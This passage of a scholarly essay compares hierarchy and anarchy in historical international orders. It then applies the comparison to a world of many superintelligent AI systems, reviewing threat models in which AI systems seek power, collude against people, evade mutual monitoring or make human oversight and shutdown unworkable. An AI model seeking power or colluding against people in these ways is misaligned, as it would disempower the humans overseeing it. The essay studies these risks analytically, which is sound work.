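The study is evidence against a prediction that Waltz drew from anarchy, but weaker evidence that the systems were not anarchic. In their concluding chapter, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) call hegemony the opposite of the balance of power. Hegemony in this sense is a distribution of strength in which one power is far ahead of the others, and nobody in such a system necessarily has a right to give orders. The United States was far ahead of every other state in 1999, when the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, described his country's entire foreign policy as aimed at a world of several poles. France had no duty to obey Washington, so Washington did not punish it for disobedience.

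Kaufman and colleagues also define hegemony more narrowly, following the political scientist Michael Doyle, as one unit's effective control over another's foreign policy. They ask how much of a system the leading state controls in this way. Britain was the hegemon of Hyderabad in this sense, and a pair like that would count as a governance hierarchy. But their test of outcomes looks for whether one state was much the strongest, which does not establish that it controlled anyone's foreign policy. Showing control requires separate evidence for each subordinate about who could sign treaties and what happened when a ruler refused an instruction.

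The difference between strength and command also separates two ways Waltz could be wrong. If states do not balance, he is wrong about how they behave under anarchy, but if one state can command another, he is wrong that the two are in anarchy with each other.

### Hierarchy within anarchy

Donnelly argued in 2009 that Waltz was wrong to treat anarchy and hierarchy as opposites. Anarchy is the absence of a ruler, so its opposite is rule, while hierarchy is ranking, so its opposite is equality. A system can therefore be both anarchic and hierarchic. In the Concert of Europe, for example, five powers ranked above the others and settled the affairs of Greece and Belgium, but nobody ruled the five.

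This accommodates the history without discarding anarchy, but it also makes hierarchy a very broad idea. Donnelly warned that calling a system a hierarchy establishes only that it is not flat. The Holy Roman Empire and British India were both hierarchies, but subordinates could take complaints against their superiors to a court only in the first.

In *Beyond anarchy*, McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon (2018) distinguish kinds of vertical stratification, or ways in which some actors rank above others. They argue that only governance hierarchy challenges the picture of states under anarchy. Waltz's theory can easily include differences in wealth, arms or prestige.

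They then propose three dimensions along which governance hierarchies differ. The first, heterogeneity of contracting, is whether the centre makes the same bargain with every part or a separate bargain with each. The second, the autonomy of the central authorities, is how far the centre can act without the parts. The third, the balance of investiture, is whether the centre installs the rulers of the parts or the parts install the rulers of the centre.

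British India and the Holy Roman Empire differ on all of these dimensions, though on the first only by degree. Britain dealt with the princely states through separate treaties and grants, acted without their consent, and claimed the right to recognise every heir. The Peace of Westphalia gave all the estates of the Holy Roman Empire the same right to make alliances, although the strongest princes had exemptions from the courts. The emperor needed the Diet's consent for war and taxes, and the electors chose him. He also invested the princes with their lands, but this was usually a formality and should carry little weight in a dimension meant to locate real power. By these measures, the Holy Roman Empire was much closer to a confederation than its name suggests.

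The three dimensions yield eight ideal types, or simplified models for comparing real cases: national-states, empires, and symmetric and asymmetric versions of federations, confederations and conciliar systems (in which members govern jointly through a council). An empire differs from a national-state chiefly because it rules different parts on different terms. McConaughey and colleagues apply the scheme to the British Empire in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and to present-day China. They give no special place to the line between domestic and international politics, on which the anarchist reply depends, so their scheme can include a province, a princely state and a member of a league.

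Some of the seven orders look less hierarchical by this standard. The Chinese emperor's position over Vietnam was mainly one of higher status, even though Vietnam was one of the two principal tributaries in the order that scholars cite most often as a peaceful hierarchy. Korea after 1637 is a stronger case, since the Qing could demand troops. The Concert's authority over Greece and Belgium was real but temporary. Whether present-day American allies are in a hierarchy depends on whether they would regard themselves as bound to obey if Washington forbade them to do something. Lake's measures of troops, trade and alliances do not settle that.

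The weakness of the approach is that a rule about authority may leave out rankings that strongly affect how states are treated. The Hague conference of 1907 seated Bulgaria and turned away Korea, formally because Japan had taken over Korea's diplomacy. But Europeans had also been quicker to accept Bulgaria as a member of their society, and a theory limited to who commands whom would leave this out.

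### Hierarchy as the basic structure

John Hobson and J. C. Sharman argued in 2005 that hierarchies have been a regular part of the international system ever since 1648. They accepted their opponents' terms by defining sovereignty as legal authority, and did not rely on the weaker claim that rich states influence poor ones. They also argued that each hierarchy lasted because of a social logic, a shared idea about who people were and who was fit to rule them. They identified religious, racial, socialist and democratic logics, and held that changes in these ideas explained much of why hierarchies rose and decayed. Hobson later went further and argued that hierarchy, not anarchy, is the core concept of international relations. Zarakol's work on hierarchy in the broad sense suggests a similar conclusion.

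Ideas about identity affected rank in the seven cases, creating distinctions that power alone does not explain. European lawyers held non-European governments to the standard of civilisation, while the mostly Christian Romanian principalities had their privileges guaranteed by the powers from a time when the principalities had hardly any army.

Showing that the ideas caused the hierarchies is more difficult. Every ruling group has some account of why it should rule, so finding one in each empire proves little. Decolonisation is a better test because the ideas changed faster than the balance of strength between Europe and many of its colonies. Kaufman and colleagues cite Robert Jackson's argument that nationalism and international acceptance of national self-determination were critical to the end of the European empires. Two world wars had also weakened the colonial powers, and the United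 States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to oppose some of them. But these pressures do not fully explain why conquest has so rarely ended a small state since.

Hobson's larger claim, that hierarchy is more basic than anarchy, fits poorly with relations among the strongest powers in each order. The Song and the Liao treated each other as equals, and so, roughly, did the five powers of 1815. Explaining how Britain ruled the princes does not explain how it dealt with Russia, since neither Britain nor Russia had a superior to appeal to. In all their cases, Kaufman and colleagues found hierarchical relations among some members and anarchical relations among others. Neither kind of relation is obviously more basic than the other.

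### How far the evidence goes

The seven cases show that layered orders existed, which hardly anyone disputed, and that these orders were too large and long-lasting to be marginal. This matters more for histories that begin with sovereign equality in 1648 than for Waltz's theory.

Seven orders that scholars study because they were ranked cannot show whether hierarchy was normal. Butcher and Griffiths's register leaves out most subordinates, and the eight ancient and early modern systems mainly show how often one state came to dominate. McConaughey and colleagues write that forms of governance hierarchy are "likely ubiquitous", and they are right to say "likely", since their two illustrations cannot establish how common such forms are. Settling the question would require a record, for many regions and centuries, of which polities had a superior and what it could command. Until such a record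 exists, the evidence better supports the claim that these hierarchies were common than the claim that they were the rule.

The evidence is most mixed for the claim that hierarchy explains conduct better than anarchy. Korea's loyalty in 1636 and Mecklenburg's survival under foreign occupation fit hierarchy better than power alone. Lake's finding on defence spending is ambiguous, since free-riding would also produce it. The failure of balancing in the eight systems contradicts one of anarchy's main predictions, but a realist such as Robert Gilpin can explain the rise of empires by the profits of conquest, without any theory of rightful authority. In anarchy's favour, rivalry among polities with no common superior explains why Romania escaped its overlord and Egypt, at least before 1914, did not.

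The two approaches also explain different things. Rank and law explain which powers a prince kept and what he could do when his superior broke a promise, while power and rivalry better explain whether the promise was still worth anything when the superior lost interest, as the Nizam found in September 1948.

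## The comparison with a world of many powerful AI systems

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to surpass people at almost every intellectual task, a level they call superintelligence. Early writing on the danger mostly imagined one such system taking over the world. But several companies and countries may build comparable systems at about the same time, in which case perhaps no system could dominate. Writers on AI disagree about whether people might then share in the balance of power among the systems, as a middling state does among great powers, or form a lower tier beneath it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether machines should hold legal rights and duties, asks whether the human legal order would "remain sovereign".

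Few of these writers take suzerains and vassals as their model. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, comes closest by describing a superintelligence with a limited role as a higher tier of government, and finds no established literature that deals directly with the idea. Comparisons with animals are more common. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses people's treatment of farm animals, pets and laboratory animals as a guide to how a superintelligence might treat weaker minds. But an animal cannot sign a treaty, petition its owner or look for a second patron, so the comparison leaves out most of what made one subordinate's position better than another's in the seven ranked orders.

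### Rivals who agree at others' expense

Pessimists often point to European colonisation. European governments distrusted one another and often fought, yet they divided Africa and much of Asia among themselves without a general war over colonies. A people that signed treaties, sought recognition as a state and relied on Europe's balance of power for protection would usually have made a disastrous mistake. Pessimists expect something similar from AI systems, which could have different designs, goals and owners and compete hard with one another, yet still settle on terms that leave people out.

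The Berlin conference fits this description closely, since its rules protected the signatories against one another and gave African rulers no right to object. But the European balance of power also protected some weaker countries. Romania and Bulgaria became independent partly because no great power would let another take them. Siam lost territory but kept its independence between British Burma and French Indochina.

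Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that the number of dominant systems matters less than whether people have any share of power. No single human or institution rules the world, he notes, "but the chimps are still disempowered relative to humans". He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in ways their makers did not intend and also drove most scientific and economic growth. Similarly, Britain and Russia had no common superior, but this anarchy did not make the Nizam of Hyderabad, an Indian prince, any less subordinate to Britain.

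*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that in every final scenario, competition among many AI systems is better for people than domination by one, although people could still end up "in a miserable position".

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, draws on earlier conquests by Spain in the Americas and Portugal around the Indian Ocean. He warns that he is not a historian and that one set of cases "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive". His cases are also all successes, so they can show that a small force sometimes overcame a much larger society, but not how often such attempts failed.

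### Playing one AI system off against another

One proposal for controlling superintelligent systems is to set them against each other. People could have one system supervise another and reward the supervisor for reporting deception. The proposal assumes that neither system is loyal to the other. It would give people something like the second patron that some Ottoman vassals had.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online post from December 2023, uses a story about a pre-industrial tribe to explain why this might fail. Two industrial nations want the tribe's land, and they hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The nation takes the offer seriously. But its representatives meet their rivals far more often than they meet him, and at one of these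 meetings they hint at his offer to gain an advantage on another matter. The rivals work out what he is planning and propose a better bargain, which the two nations make at his expense. On this account, the strong can exploit the weak together, despite their hostility, because they negotiate with each other faster and more often than the weak can negotiate with either.

Something like this happened to King Norodom of Cambodia when France and Siam settled their rival claims over him between themselves, and to Egypt in the Anglo-French agreement of 1904.

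Frequent negotiation was not always enough, however. The powers that guaranteed Romania's privileges dealt with one another constantly, yet they could not agree to undo Cuza's double election in 1859. They had no solution they all preferred, because the principalities lay between Russia and the Ottoman heartland, and whoever controlled them would have gained on the others. African coasts were easier to divide. AI systems could also divide the electricity and computer chips they wanted, so the colonial cases may be the better guide. The Romanian case would be a closer match if a small lead in chips let one system overpower the rest, since each system would then have a reason to resist the others' gains.

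The first reply to the post makes a different objection, that some AI systems will probably share human values to some degree and would naturally form a coalition with people at its centre. Systems with unrelated goals might then band together in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The story of the tribe leaves out this possibility, but the outcome for people would depend on how far the friendly systems' goals overlapped with human ones. Russia shared a religion with the eastern Georgians and promised them protection, but it annexed their kingdom 18 years later.

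### When a superintelligence would rather tax than steal

The most detailed hopeful argument comes from economics, in Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), which accepts several of the pessimists' assumptions. The superintelligence in his model wants as many resources as it can get, gives no weight to human welfare and, in most versions, is too strong for any government to punish. It wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc, and people own the zinc. Thompson asks when it would not steal all of it, and weakens the human position step by step.

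| Situation | What restrains the AI system | If the restraint works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish it | Fines, or limits on its electricity, computing and internet access | It buys the zinc | It steals, because punishing it would cost people more than the theft does |
| It is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals | People can move production to a rival's area | It takes part of the zinc in each period | It takes everything once, people move away, and the rival takes a smaller share |
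| People cannot escape it | Its future income depends on what people produce | It taxes them | It takes everything, and people produce much less afterwards |
| It has only one chance to take anything | People produce only enough for themselves unless it pays in advance | It pays, and they deliver | It ignores them, and they live at subsistence level |

In the second and third situations, the result depends on the system's patience. Suppose taking everything yields *S* now and *s* in each later period, when there is less to take, while taking only part yields *T* in every period. The system holds back if δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value it puts today on a unit of income in the next period. For example, if taking everything yields 100 once and 10 in each later period, while taxation yields 40 every time, the system taxes as long as δ is at least two-thirds.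 Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily. A digital system that can back itself up has no natural lifespan, so nearly all its income lies in the future.

In this model, collusion among AI systems would therefore move people from the second situation to the third, where they cannot leave but the system still has a reason to keep them productive. Collusion alone would not produce the worst outcome, which Thompson concludes can occur only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and the system is impatient.

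Thompson also says that human welfare gets worse with each step. The first step clearly makes people worse off, since they go from selling their zinc to losing part of it. The model's payoffs do not establish the rest of the ranking. Thompson uses the same symbol for people's loss when a system with rivals takes part of their zinc and when a system without rivals taxes them. Trade on credit, when it works, gives people the same payoff as ordinary trade, the highest in the model. However, people clearly have fewer ways to respond to how they are treated.

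People could avoid the worst outcome and still not be free. Thompson applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence that enslaves people. A patient owner would provide food, education and health care if these raised output, which Thompson presents as protection against gratuitous cruelty.

The history of British India supports part of the argument. Britain largely stopped annexing princely states after a rebellion had shown the risks of annexation, and it benefited from the princes' cheap administration for another ninety years. Hyderabad also offers a partial test of whether people can protect themselves by leaving. When cultivators abandoned the land, the East India Company put British officers over the districts, so the cultivators limited one ruler's demands by bringing in a stronger ruler.

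The model is much less reassuring if the superior wants the land and doesn't need what its inhabitants produce. The Maasai had a treaty, but the government in British East Africa still moved them out of their northern reserve. In the model, people make the zinc, so a thief who takes everything reduces the future supply. An AI system that could mine zinc with its own machines would not reduce its future supply by taking the mine.

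Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might mine zinc more efficiently than people but leave the mining to people because it has more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing tiny machines. Critics reply that companies can cheaply copy AI systems but not human workers. If copies can do the mining for less than it costs to feed the miners, the gains from trade may be too small to keep people alive, and the land and energy that people use become worth more in other uses. Comparative advantage also doesn't show that a superintelligence would gain more by trading with people than by taking what they have.

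Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might then bargain with it to stop, but only if they had something it valued, which is doubtful if the system is indifferent and self-sufficient.

### A law that the strong need too

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that it matters more for people to share a legal order with AI systems than to share values with them. He compares people in a world of far more capable machines to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have few skills to sell, so they mostly want a country that respects property. If the machines rely on the same law to keep peace among themselves and to deal with people, breaking it to rob people would endanger that peace. Others add that every individual today is far weaker than the rest of society combined,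 yet most people do not live in fear of it because the law protects them.

The Holy Roman Empire shows how such a mechanism could work. Frederick II of Prussia had little respect for the Empire, but he wanted its rules kept in force because they restrained the Habsburgs. The same rules protected abbeys that ruled only a few villages. Small states since 1945 have similarly benefited from a ban on conquest that larger states also want.

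The weak point is the assumption that everyone has the same law. Nineteenth-century Europeans followed detailed rules with one another and different ones elsewhere. British officials in India held that neither international law nor the ordinary law of British India fully governed the princely states. The princes eventually became pensioners, and India later abolished their pensions. When the International Court of Justice upheld the loss of Bakassi in 2002, it relied on an old distinction between states and local rulers who were not states. AI systems could likewise honour contracts among themselves while applying different rules to human property.

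Some critics doubt that AI systems would need law. They argue that two systems could combine their goals into one weighted goal and give their resources to a successor that pursues it, leaving no disputes for a court to settle. Others think agreement might be harder for AI systems than for people, because a program that can copy itself anywhere is difficult to punish for breaking an agreement, and goals spread through a neural network may be impossible to write down and combine. If they are right, AI systems would have more use for a common legal order, and people would have a better chance of benefiting from it.

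*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes such an order as an AI "Leviathan", in which many AI agents delegate power to a common institution in exchange for protection. The institution could stop any one agent from seizing control only while no agent is stronger than the rest combined. The paper warns that power often becomes highly concentrated and that the members might collude against people. Both dangers have precedents. One state came to dominate many of the ancient and early modern systems that Kaufman and his co-authors studied, and in 1803 the Diet of the Holy Roman Empire ratified the abolition of most of its smaller members. Those members had seats in the Diet, whereas people might have none in an institution that AI systems set up for themselves.

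Rost raises the deeper question of whether people could use legal protection even if they had it. Theories of government assume that the governed can understand their governors well enough to judge them. Voters can follow a minister's reasons, and a legislature can tell when a central bank is failing. Rost tests a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate on six requirements and finds that it structurally fails four of them. The six are legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correcting or shutting it down, freedom from arbitrary power, limited scope, and resilience under stress. Better institutions might fix the failures of scope and resilience, but Rost thinks the other two need new theory, because people could not follow the reasons for the system's decisions and the gap in ability would be permanent. The usual safeguards would also weaken together, since they all rely on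 the same human capacity for oversight.

Subordinates who won legal arguments in the past had this capacity. Travancore's chief minister read the same treatises as the British officials he was arguing with. The German electors understood how the emperor had suspended the duke of Mecklenburg-Schwerin, and wrote a rule against it. In 1928 Britain refused to show the princes' lawyers its manual of political practice. This was a mild version of the difficulty, because the lawyers could have read the manual if they had obtained it.

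Rost considers a single authority, but if there were several AI systems, one might explain and check another's decisions on people's behalf. People would then depend on the system doing the checking, much as the Mecklenburg nobles depended on Hanover, which enforced the judgment in their favor for its own reasons.

### Where the historical comparison breaks down

Colonised peoples could learn their rulers' techniques, and many did. Vietnam and Korea adopted Chinese bureaucracy and used it to raise armies that made them hard to conquer. Indian and African lawyers and politicians used European ideas of sovereignty and self-determination against European rule. If AI systems stay far ahead of people in every field, people could use the systems' inventions but could not learn to match the systems themselves. The comparison would then be too optimistic, because colonised peoples could catch up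 while they waited for their rulers to weaken.

Another difference could make the comparison too pessimistic. People build AI systems, own them and choose what to train them for, whereas no colonised people designed its colonisers. Sceptics about an AI takeover stress that each system starts out serving particular people, inside a human economy and under human law, and they see no reason why such systems would naturally form a coalition against everyone else.

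One pessimist answers with a thought experiment about Atlantis, an imaginary island whose cliffs make invasion impossible. In 1500 its people begin to buy European goods and hire European workers, but forbid themselves to learn European languages or ideas. By 1800 the Europeans on the island outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and run their businesses and research. Although the Atlanteans chose the terms on which they admitted every European, it is hard to believe the Atlanteans would still be in control.

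The Nizam of Hyderabad had a similar but less extreme experience. He accepted the Company's troops for protection, and the Company was soon influencing his choice of ministers. Carlsmith expects competition to put similar pressure on people who could otherwise refuse to use dangerous systems. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. If the chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns, somebody will use them, and those who refuse will fall behind.

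Carlsmith does not think power-seeking systems would necessarily succeed. A system that outperforms the best individual worker may still be weaker than a large human organisation that uses other AI systems. Some routes to power would also be slow and conspicuous, because they require factories, laboratories and experiments, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. While AI systems pursued these routes, people would still be useful to them and could still punish some of them, as in the first situation of Thompson's model.

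The closest historical case of subordinates appointing their own superior is the Holy Roman Empire, where the electors made each new emperor sign a list of conditions. People have a similar opportunity to set conditions for each new generation of AI systems, as long as they still decide whether to release it. But the electors also kept their own lands and soldiers, so an emperor who ignored his promises still faced rulers who could resist him. People who had handed their defence, industry and research to AI systems would have little to rely on except the systems' promises.
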